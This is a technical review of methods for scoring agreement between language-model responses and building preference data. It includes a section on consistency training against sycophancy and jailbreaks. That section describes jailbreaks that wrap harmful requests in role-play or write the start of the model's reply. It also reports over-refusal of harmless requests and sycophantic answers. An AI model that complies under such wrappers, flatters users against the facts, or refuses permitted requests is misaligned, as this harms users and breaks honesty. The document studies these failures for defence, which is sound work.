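Some embedding models use only a narrow part of the available space, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts get similar vectors. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.3 to 0.5 between texts for a Sentence-BERT model, which is trained specifically to compare sentences, and far higher ones for DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared similarity measures on 19 models. Cosine worked best when the differences between texts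 were spread evenly over many directions, as they were in the embedding models commonly used for retrieval. When a few directions dominated, other measures did better, and removing those directions restored cosine's performance.

Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may be why their clusters were poorly separated. For their main embedding model, the simpler fact that responses to the same prompt are about the same thing looks more important. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model on open-ended questions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.90 between two responses from one language model to the same prompt, but only about 0.1 between randomly paired responses. The embeddings were therefore spread out overall, but each candidate pool occupied a small part of the space.

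A made-up example shows how this blurs the clusters. Suppose the topic accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length, the wording and method for 8%, and the final answer for 2%, and that any parts that differ between two responses are at right angles. Two responses on the same topic then have a cosine of 0.98 if they share the wording and method but not the answer, and 0.92 if they share the answer but not the wording and method. Clustering therefore groups responses by wording, as happened with the pens.

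Removing the topic would not help. It would make every distance ten times as large, but the silhouette score depends only on ratios of distances, so it would select the same clusters. The clusters are wrong because the answer contributes so little to the differences that remain.

### Other embedding models on maths

Two other studies selected maths solutions by embedding similarity and found smaller gains. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) linked similar responses in a network, split the network into groups and chose the best-connected response in the largest group. With 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 300 MATH500 problems, Sentence-BERT embeddings gave 70.67% accuracy, no better than the 70.98% for a single response. Replacing the embeddings with a measure of shared word sequences gave 78.00%. On HumanEval, the Sentence-BERT version scored 72.56%, compared with 69.89% for a single response.

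Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested whether training the embedding model would help. They took groups of about ten responses to a question and trained Sentence-BERT to move responses with the same final answer closer together and the others further apart. The labels were the answers the language model had given, so this required no answer key. On MATH, with ten responses from Llama-3.1 8B, the results were:

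| Selection method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single response | 39.4 |
| Standard Sentence-BERT | 43.9 |
| Sentence-BERT trained to group by answer | 50.4 |
| Exact-match vote | 52.5 |

Training more than doubled the gain from embeddings, which shows that a vector for a full response can represent the answer much better than standard embeddings do. But the training needs responses with extractable answers, and a developer who has those can simply take a majority vote. Training would be worthwhile for tasks without such answers, but the improvement nearly vanished there. Accuracy on HumanEval stayed at 56.7%, and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose only from 42.7% to 43.1%.

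### Similarity to a correct answer

Some studies compare each response with a reference answer instead of with a pool. This test is easier because the reference is known to be right, but the results conflict. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, the mean cosine similarity to the reference was 0.695 for answers that a judge model marked correct and 0.284 for those it marked incorrect. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether language models recognise particular people. Its means were 0.88 for responses that showed recognition and 0.80 for those that didn't, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

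The difference is probably due to the kinds of wrong answers involved. The incorrect medical answers contained only 21% of the reference's words, compared with 71% for the correct ones, but an invented biography of a computer scientist can describe the right field in the usual terms and still be false. Responses in a candidate pool are more like the biographies, since they all address the same prompt. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that even a reference answer and its negation had very similar embeddings.

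Two studies reached opposite conclusions on HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that cosine similarity ranked a correct answer above a fabricated one 94.1% of the time. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) set a cutoff designed to catch nearly all fabrications and found that it also rejected every correct answer. The studies used different methods, but both results could hold even for a single score. If 5.9% of fabrications scored above every correct answer and the rest scored below them all, the ranking would be right 94.1% of the time, yet any cutoff that caught 95% of fabrications would reject all the correct answers. For preference pairs, the ranking matters more than the cutoff, but a fabrication that scores above every correct answer would still become the chosen response.

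### Human judgements of agreement

Embedding similarity could measure agreement well even if it is a poor guide to correctness. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, using ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings. When the researchers averaged each response's similarity to the other nine, as in the general recipe for scoring a pool, the correlation was about 0.8.

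These correlations combine responses from many prompts, so they partly reflect that some prompts produce more uniform responses than others. Building a pair requires ranking responses to a single prompt, which may be harder. The match was also weaker on questions from real users than on questions about short stories. For Llama's responses, the correlation for pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.70.

Qiu and colleagues found a weaker relationship with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model used in EBA. On 90 pairs of responses to open-ended questions, its similarity scores correlated at 0.417 with human ratings of shared meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same model raised this to 0.606. The difference suggests that a single vector for a long response loses details that people notice. A developer could use sentence matching as the consistency metric for long responses, but Qiu and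 colleagues did not test whether it would select better responses.

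## Entailment, text metrics and model judges compared

Two answers can be close in wording and still contradict each other. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They don't report cosines for these answers, but embeddings that barely change when a number is altered or a one-character bug is introduced are unlikely to distinguish the two.

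A developer can replace cosine similarity with a different test of agreement without changing the rest of the recipe. Most experiments that do this date from 2023 and 2024 and use models much weaker than current ones, so the differences between the tests matter more than the absolute scores.

### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. By this test, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent answers to a question about the capital of France, but the two answers about sotorasib are not equivalent.

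Two responses should count as agreeing only if each entails the other. "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million" entails "The bridge opened in 1932", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one. If one direction were enough, the longer answer would count as agreeing with the shorter one even if the model had invented the cost.

The test turns a pool into clusters as follows:

1. The first answer starts a cluster.
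2. A language model compares the next answer with one member of each existing cluster, in both directions, and labels each direction as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
3. If both labels are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster. If no cluster matches, it starts a new one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every answer has a cluster.

Comparing an answer with only one member of each cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive. A model's labels aren't always transitive, so the order of the answers can affect the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label equivalence because it agreed well with human raters.

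Farquhar and colleagues use the clusters' vote shares to calculate semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over all clusters,

where p_c is the vote share of cluster c. (Another version uses the model's own probabilities in place of vote shares and performs about as well.) SE is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they scatter. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.790, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691.

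This result supports using meaning clusters to decide which prompts to keep, but it doesn't show which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Entropy can also mislead as a filter for preference data. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90. If they split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it rises to 1.23, even though the leading answer is further ahead of the runner-up. The leading answer's vote share and its lead over the runner-up are more useful for making pairs.

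Two-way entailment can be too strict. A model gave two answers about the launch of a television service, "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998". The date implies the year but not vice versa, so the answers ended up in different clusters. In preference training, a correct but less precise answer could therefore become the rejected response.

Strictness is a bigger problem with long texts, because two biographies of the same person will almost never imply each other in full. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the entailment test compared those answers with the claim. The resulting entropy identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

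### Universal self-consistency

A language model can also compare the whole pool at once. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the responses into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. This requires no answer extraction or clustering, and the model can judge consistency differently for each task. In one example, the answers were lists of names and no two lists matched, so the model selected the list whose entries appeared most often in the others.

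The table shows accuracy with eight responses per prompt. The vote in the fourth column is based on final answers for maths and program outputs for code. BIRD-SQL consists of database queries, and ARCADE consists of Python code for data analysis.

| Task | Model | Random response (%) | Task-matched vote (%) | Universal self-consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
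| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | 26.3 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| BIRD-SQL | GPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| ARCADE | GPT-3.5 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| TruthfulQA | PaLM 2-L | 62.9 | – | 67.7 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | – | 82.5 |

On maths and code, the model's choice was almost as accurate as the task-matched vote, even though the model never ran the code. Response order made little difference. Over five random orders, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on TruthfulQA. Pool size mattered more, since accuracy on GSM8K fell when the pool grew to 16.

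The method may be less dependable on harder code. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) includes two of a model's explanations for its choices. On a GSM8K problem the model checked the answers step by step, but on a LiveCodeBench problem it went straight to a conclusion. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but a developer who can run the programs has little reason to rely on this method.

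For summaries, selecting the most detailed candidate raised ROUGE-1 more than selecting the most consistent one. On government reports, Chen and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 scores of 38.5 for a random choice, 40.2 for the most consistent summary and 42.4 for the most detailed. On television transcripts, the scores were 30.2, 31.7 and 33.0, in the same order. Some of the extra gain from selecting for detail may reflect length, because a longer summary has more chances to match words in the reference.

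Universal self-consistency returns a single response and no ranking. It can therefore supply the chosen response in a preference pair, but the developer needs another way to find the rejected one.

### Pairs for factual answers

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, trained the same models on pairs built in different ways. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Llama-2, and split TruthfulQA into 41 questions for training, 41 for development and 735 for testing. Each model wrote 30 short answers per question, and one of three rules sorted them for DPO:

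- **Clusters of equivalent answers.** Every answer in the largest cluster is a chosen response, and every other answer is a rejected one. The clustering comes from earlier work by three of Farquhar's team.
- **Universal self-consistency.** GPT-3.5 selects the most consistent answer. The cluster that contains it supplies the chosen responses, and all the other answers are rejected.
- **Self-evaluation.** The model reads each answer separately and estimates the probability that it is true. The highest-scoring 30% (for Llama) or 50% (for Llama-2) are chosen and the rest are rejected.

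Only the first two rules use agreement. All three produce many pairs per question, because any chosen answer can go with any rejected one. With 15 of each, there are up to 225 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the self-evaluator to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using 82,362 questions with known answers and 30 sampled answers to each. The table includes results with and without this training. All figures are percentages, and "useful" means both true and informative.

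| Source of pairs | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, true | Llama, useful | Llama-2, multiple choice | Llama-2, true | Llama-2, useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.60 | 30.40 | 26.90 | 28.90 | 50.41 | 39.04 |
| Equivalence clusters | 37.26 | 33.29 | 31.78 | 42.47 | 44.38 | 42.33 |
| Universal self-consistency | 38.63 | 41.92 | 38.77 | 40.55 | 44.66 | 43.84 |
| Self-evaluation, no extra training | 36.59 | 42.88 | 41.51 | 43.15 | 44.52 | 41.10 |
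| Self-evaluation, extra training | 45.48 | 47.40 | 45.75 | 44.10 | 55.07 | 53.42 |

Both agreement rules gave more useful answers than the starting model but fewer than trained self-evaluation, which led by 7 points on Llama and nearly 10 on Llama-2. The trained evaluator had learned from tens of thousands of known answers, so its lead doesn't show that self-evaluation is better when there are no labels. Without that training, self-evaluation gave more useful answers than both agreement rules on Llama but fewer than both on Llama-2.

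The comparison between the two agreement rules isn't quite even either, because universal self-consistency relied on GPT-3.5, a stronger model than the one being trained. That may explain its 7-point lead over equivalence clusters on Llama. On Llama-2 the gap was only 1.5 points, which is too small to mean much with 735 questions.

In the Llama-2 results, the share of false answers also rose under both agreement rules, from about 50% to 55%, while the share of useful answers went up. Both shares could rise because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true but not informative. True but uninformative answers fell from 11% of the starting model's output to 2% after training on clusters and 1% after training on universal self-consistency. Non-answers were probably a minority in most pools, so both rules would have rejected them, and the model learned to guess more often. A developer who wants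 a model to admit ignorance would have to handle such answers separately.

For biographies, Zhang and colleagues tested FactTune-MC, an older agreement method that scores individual claims by how consistently the model supports them. Llama-2 trained this way wrote 12.6 correct facts per biography instead of 8.8, but also 16.2 incorrect ones instead of 12.7. The share of correct facts rose only from 40.5% to 42.7%, so the model mainly made more claims. Trained self-evaluation produced 12.1 correct facts and 14.4 incorrect ones, and raised the share to 46.5%.

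*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each response as factual or not, and swaps the two responses in a pair if only the rejected one is factual. This would correct pairs that agreement-based selection had inverted, but it needs a source of factuality labels.

### Each response as a reference answer

Many automatic measures, including ROUGE and some model judges, score a response by comparing it with a reference answer. Minimum Bayes risk selection makes these measures usable without one, by letting every sampled response serve as the reference in turn. If u(y, y*) is the utility of response y when y* is the reference, the method estimates the expected utility of y as

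U(y) = E[u(y, y*)] ≈ (1/k) Σ u(y, yⱼ), summed over all k responses in the pool.

The expectation is over all the responses the model might give, and the pool is a sample of them. The average is essentially the score in the general recipe, with u in place of G.

This is the ranking step of semantic voting when u is cosine similarity. If u is instead 1 when two texts entail each other and 0 otherwise, U is the vote share of a response's cluster.

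Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared four kinds of utility on general requests, such as advice, explanations and creative writing. They sampled 30 responses per prompt from five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The utilities were:

- ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.
- BERTScore, which compares the two texts token by token, using a vector for each token in its context.
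- The cosine between single vectors for whole responses, from an embedding model called SFR-Embedder.
- A score from 1 to 5 by Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained as a judge, which reads the prompt, the response and the reference.

The next table shows the average change from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of prompts on which a response beats GPT-4's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores responses out of 10. GPT-4o was the judge for both.

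| Selection by | AlpacaEval (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| Embedding similarity | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Judge without a reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| Judge with the other responses as references | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Length (longest response) | −3.51 | −0.04 |

Embedding similarity was the only one of the four utilities that did worse than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues suggest that embedding models learn broad differences between passages and miss finer ones between similar responses. BERTScore keeps a vector for every token, so its better result fits this explanation. Embedding similarity also tended to select longer responses, which AlpacaEval's length adjustment may have penalised.

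The result depends on the embedding model. On two of the Llama models, SFR-Embedder lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.45 points and NV-Embed by 0.50, but Nomic raised it by 1.60. ROUGE-1 raised it slightly more than Nomic did, by 1.85 points, and the judge raised it much more, by 3.35.

The judge's instructions list helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, so its score combines similarity to the other responses with an assessment of quality, and its lead is not due to agreement alone. Comparing the same judge with and without references gives some idea of what agreement adds. On MT-Bench, references improved the results for all six judges that Wu and colleagues tried. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the gain over greedy decoding rose from 0.06 to 0.41.

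Part of that improvement may come from averaging. A judge without references scores each response once, while a judge with references scores it 30 times, so random errors partly cancel out in the average. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it by having the judge score each response 30 times without references.

They also compared the judge with universal self-consistency on two Llama-3.1 models. Universal self-consistency raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.35 points and the judge by 4.85. But the prompt for universal self-consistency told the model to consider only consistency, while the judge took quality into account, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from comparing responses in pairs.

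A good reward model can make it unnecessary to measure agreement between responses. On MT-Bench, selecting responses with Starling-RM-7B, which scores each response on its own, gained 0.34 points over greedy decoding, compared with 0.28 for Prometheus with references. Starling was trained on preference data, so this approach is an option only where a suitable reward model already exists.

### Training on the selected pairs

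Wu and colleagues then used the rankings to make preference pairs. They started with Llama-2 models that had learned to follow instructions from 3,000 examples, sampled 12 responses to each of 3,000 new prompts, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this twice with fresh prompts. The table shows the results after three rounds of DPO, with greedy decoding. The paper's ROUGE figures appear to be under the wrong column headings, so they are rearranged here to match its text.

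| Source of pairs | AlpacaEval, 7B (%) | AlpacaEval, 13B (%) | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| ROUGE-1 | 5.42 | 8.31 | 5.67 | 5.91 |
| Judge without a reference | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Judge with the other responses as references | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

Selecting responses with ROUGE improved all five models in the earlier experiment, but training on pairs built with ROUGE left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged. This is probably because a response with low word overlap can be unusual rather than bad, which makes it a misleading choice for the rejected response. The two experiments used different starting models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues did not train on pairs built with BERTScore or embeddings.

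The judge's pairs worked well even though it ranked responses within each pool poorly. On responses from Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation between Prometheus's scores and GPT-4o's was only 0.12, and the highest for any judge was 0.14. As with semantic voting, pairing responses from the two ends of the ranking probably helped, and some responses may have been too similar for either model to order consistently.

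Four volunteers checked the results for the 13B model on 60 prompts. On 28 prompts they preferred the response from the model trained with references, on 6 they preferred the starting model's, and the other 26 were draws. For the model trained without references, the figures were 20, 7 and 33.

The improvement was mainly in writing. On AlpacaEval's maths questions, the 7B model did not improve and the 13B model got worse, probably because only about 0.1% of the training prompts involved maths. On TruthfulQA, the 7B model gained one point and the 13B model lost one, so better-liked answers were not more truthful overall.

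The judge doesn't have to be a specialist model. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged responses during the training of Llama-3-8B, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.52, compared with 7.55 when Prometheus was the judge. This is close to self-improvement, but the judge was a version of the model that had already been through much more training.

### Metric bias

A model trained with one metric can improve on that metric without getting better. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how far a model's score and its quality can diverge. They ranked sampled translations by their average BLEURT score against one another and trained BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on pairs from the ranking. They varied β, the constant in the DPO loss that limits how far the model moves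 from its reference model. The table gives Chinese-to-English results on a held-out test set.

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

At β = 0.1, the model scored much higher on BLEURT, the metric used to build the pairs, but much lower on BLEU and COMET. Yang and colleagues noticed that its translations had become repetitive, which BLEU and COMET penalised heavily. A developer who checked only BLEURT would have chosen β = 0.3, where the COMET score was 3.5 points below the starting model's. At β = 0.9, all three metrics improved, though the gain in BLEURT was much smaller.

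With suitable settings, the trained model matched the benefit of selection without sampling many translations. For Chinese to English, BLOOMZ-mt with ordinary decoding reached 63.9 BLEURT after training, compared with 63.4 for the untrained model when it selected from 32 translations. Where selection didn't clearly help, training could do harm. For French to English, selecting from 32 translations raised one fine-tuned model's COMET score only from 86.6 to 86.9, and training on the pairs lowered it to 83.4. It is therefore useful to test a metric for selection before training, but the ROUGE experiment shows that a good result in this test doesn't guarantee that training will help.

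Kovacs and colleagues measured the same bias across many metrics used only for selection. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Translations selected with a reference-based metric always scored best on that metric, and they also tended to score well on related metrics. Compared with greedy decoding, for example, selecting with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 but lowered sentence-level BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1.

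A drop in BLEU could just mean that the translations used different words, so the human ratings are more informative. Raters used professional-style error scoring on 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and selection with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, they rated the translations selected by MetricX significantly worse. Fluency often improved, but accuracy fell in most language pairs.

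In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies, in Chinese, "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". Two metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suffer partly because metrics such as MetricX compare translations with one another but not with the source text, so a translation can score higher for containing a mistake that many others share.

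Testing with a different metric, as Ichihara and colleagues did, isn't enough if the two metrics share weaknesses. In the seller example, both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scored the wrong translation above the correct one that greedy decoding produced.

The best method in the human evaluation ranked all 128 translations by each of several metrics and selected the one with the best average rank. It beat greedy decoding by a statistically significant margin. Average ranks would also suit preference pairs, because they identify the worst response as well as the best, but Kovacs and colleagues did not train a model on pairs chosen this way.

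Rankings from single metrics may still be useful for training, even though the metrics failed to beat greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is often better than a typical sampled response, while a preference pair only needs its chosen response to be better than its rejected one. Given that failure, though, a developer should have people check some of the pairs before trusting the metric used to select them.

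### The cost of comparing responses

The agreement tests differ greatly in how many times a model has to run. The table leaves out comparisons of a response with itself.

| Test | Model runs for k responses | k = 12 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | k | 12 | 30 |
| Judge without a reference | k | 12 | 30 |
| Universal self-consistency | 1, with all k responses in the prompt | 1 | 1 |
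| Two-way entailment | 2(k − 1) to k(k − 1) | 22 to 132 | 58 to 870 |
| Judge with the other responses as references | k(k − 1) | 132 | 870 |

Two-way entailment takes the least compute when all the answers agree, because it compares each new answer with only one cluster. It takes the most when no two answers agree, but an agreement threshold would discard those prompts anyway.

A judge that compares every pair takes a lot of compute because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. One round of Wu and colleagues' training data, with 12 responses to each of 3,000 prompts, takes about 396,000 comparisons. The benefit of selection levelled off at around 20 responses, so larger pools bring diminishing returns. The developer needs these comparisons only while building the data, because the trained model answers with a single response.

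A first filter that takes little compute can reduce the number of comparisons. Kovacs and colleagues scored all 128 translations with metrics that need no reference, kept the best 32, and compared only those. If the 32 serve as one another's references, this takes 992 comparisons instead of 16,256. For preference pairs, however, the filter would also remove the worst responses, so the developer would have to take the rejected response from those the filter discarded.

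Universal self-consistency needs only one run, but every response has to fit in the prompt. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens per response, so a pool of 30 could take up more than 30,000 tokens. Llama-2 accepts 4,096 tokens and Llama-3 accepts 8,192, so they switched to Llama-3.1, which accepts 128,000, for that comparison. Even when all the responses fit, the model still has to keep track of them, and the drop in accuracy with 16 responses on GSM8K suggests that it can lose track long before the prompt is full.

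## Same behaviour under a changed prompt: sycophancy and jailbreaks

The methods so far compare several responses to one prompt. A developer can also compare responses to two versions of a prompt that should get the same treatment. A model is sycophantic if, for example, it picks a wrong answer to a maths question because the user said they liked that answer. In a jailbreak, the user surrounds a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play scenario, and the model answers it even though it would have refused if asked directly.

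Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both failures as a lack of consistency. They call the request alone the clean prompt and the same request with added text the wrapped prompt. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one. It needs no vote or similarity score, because the developer assumes the response to the clean prompt is better.

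### Three ways to use the two prompts

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model responds to the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then raises the probability of exactly that text after the wrapped prompt.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token it reads. The loss is the average of

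‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here h is an activation of the model in training and h₀ is the matching activation of the model before training. If the wrapped prompt is a user's opinion followed by a question, the shared tokens are the question. ACT doesn't train on responses at all.

To check that matching activations could work, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean-prompt activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with ACT achieved about two-fifths of that gain, reaching 64%.

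The third method, DPO, served as a baseline. For each wrapped prompt, the chosen response is the model's response to the clean prompt, and the rejected response is its response to the wrapped one. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. In every jailbreak pair, therefore, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is a compliant answer.

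### Results on sycophancy

The researchers trained on multiple-choice questions to which they had added a user's preference for a wrong answer. They tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The table shows how often, in percent, each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
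| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

ACT and BCT did about equally well, and none of the three methods changed accuracy on the unmodified questions by more than 2.5 points. Using responses from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

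DPO helped most on the model that was initially most sycophantic and did harm on the least sycophantic one. This may be because the sycophancy pairs weren't filtered. The paper describes a filter for the jailbreak pairs but no similar one for the sycophancy pairs. If Gemini resisted the cues in training as often as in the test, about six in seven of its rejected responses were not sycophantic, and DPO made those less probable too. The paper doesn't test this explanation. A developer could avoid the problem by using final-answer equality to drop every pair whose responses give the same answer.

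### Results on jailbreaks

Two test sets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, measure how often a jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmful request. Two others, XSTest and WildJailbreak, contain harmless requests that look harmful, so a low score means the model refuses too much. All figures are percentages of requests answered.

| Model and training | ClearHarm (harmful) | WildguardTest (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
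|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

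BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT but caused more unnecessary refusals. DPO was about as protective as BCT, but all five models answered fewer harmless requests with DPO, averaged over the two sets. Those sets have only 86 and 105 requests, so most of the gaps between DPO and BCT could be due to chance, but Gemini's fall on WildJailbreak, from 98.1% to 63.8%, is too large to be. Every training example called for a refusal, and Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce unnecessary refusals.

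ACT's weakness also varied by model. On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut the ClearHarm rate from 71.3% to 13.5% with no loss on harmless requests, while BCT cut it to 3.5%.

### Which kind of sameness worked

Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to fail in training or to do much better than BCT. They point out that ACT's loss covers only the text after the wrapper, which weakens it against jailbreaks that add text at the end. They also speculate that ACT teaches the model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model less sycophantic but moved its activations for the two prompts further apart, so a model can respond to two prompts in the same way while processing them differently. In their summary, they recommend BCT because it is simpler to run.

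BCT's advantage on jailbreaks is not settled. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with BCT on jailbreaks, and its ClearHarm rate went from 49% to 51%. The starting rate was lower than in the earlier study, so the tests were not identical. BCT did better on failures that develop during a response. When an attacker wrote the first words of the model's reply, BCT eliminated the attack's effect, while matching internal states gave almost no training signal.

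The same study shows that training for consistency on one problem can make another worse. Training the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers raised its ClearHarm rate from 49% to 87%. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

BCT defines sameness more strictly than necessary, since it trains the model to reproduce one particular text when many others would be just as good. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) loosens this definition. The model writes its own response to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy scores how probable each token would have been after the clean prompt. Averaged over three models, this method reduced the share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong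 answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. Jailbreak training with BCT also reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on three general benchmarks, while the newer method preserved much more of its ability.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) trains a model to give the answer that a cue suggests about as often with the cue as without it. A classifier records only whether each response gives that answer, so the response's wording doesn't matter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared this method with BCT, ACT and a method that matches attention patterns, all on the same data. Rate matching generalised best to new kinds of cue, but on the smaller of the two models, much of its lead came from a tendency to answer D.

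None of the four methods taught the models to tell a correct cue from a wrong one. Both kinds lost about as much influence. The clean prompt therefore doesn't always supply the better response for a preference pair. Gupta and colleagues included 239 training questions with a correct cue, and Gemma gave a different answer to 144 of them without the cue. A DPO pair made from one of these would favour the wrong answer whenever the cue had led the model to the right one. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by using only wrong cues, but that requires an answer key.

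### Refusals, negation and embeddings

A developer who wants to filter pairs by behaviour needs a way to tell whether two responses do the same thing. Suppose someone asks for a stranger's home address. One model replies, "I can't help with that." Another explains that sharing a private address could put the person at risk and suggests writing to their employer. Both refuse, but they share few words. The second refusal might share many more words with a reply that gives the address.

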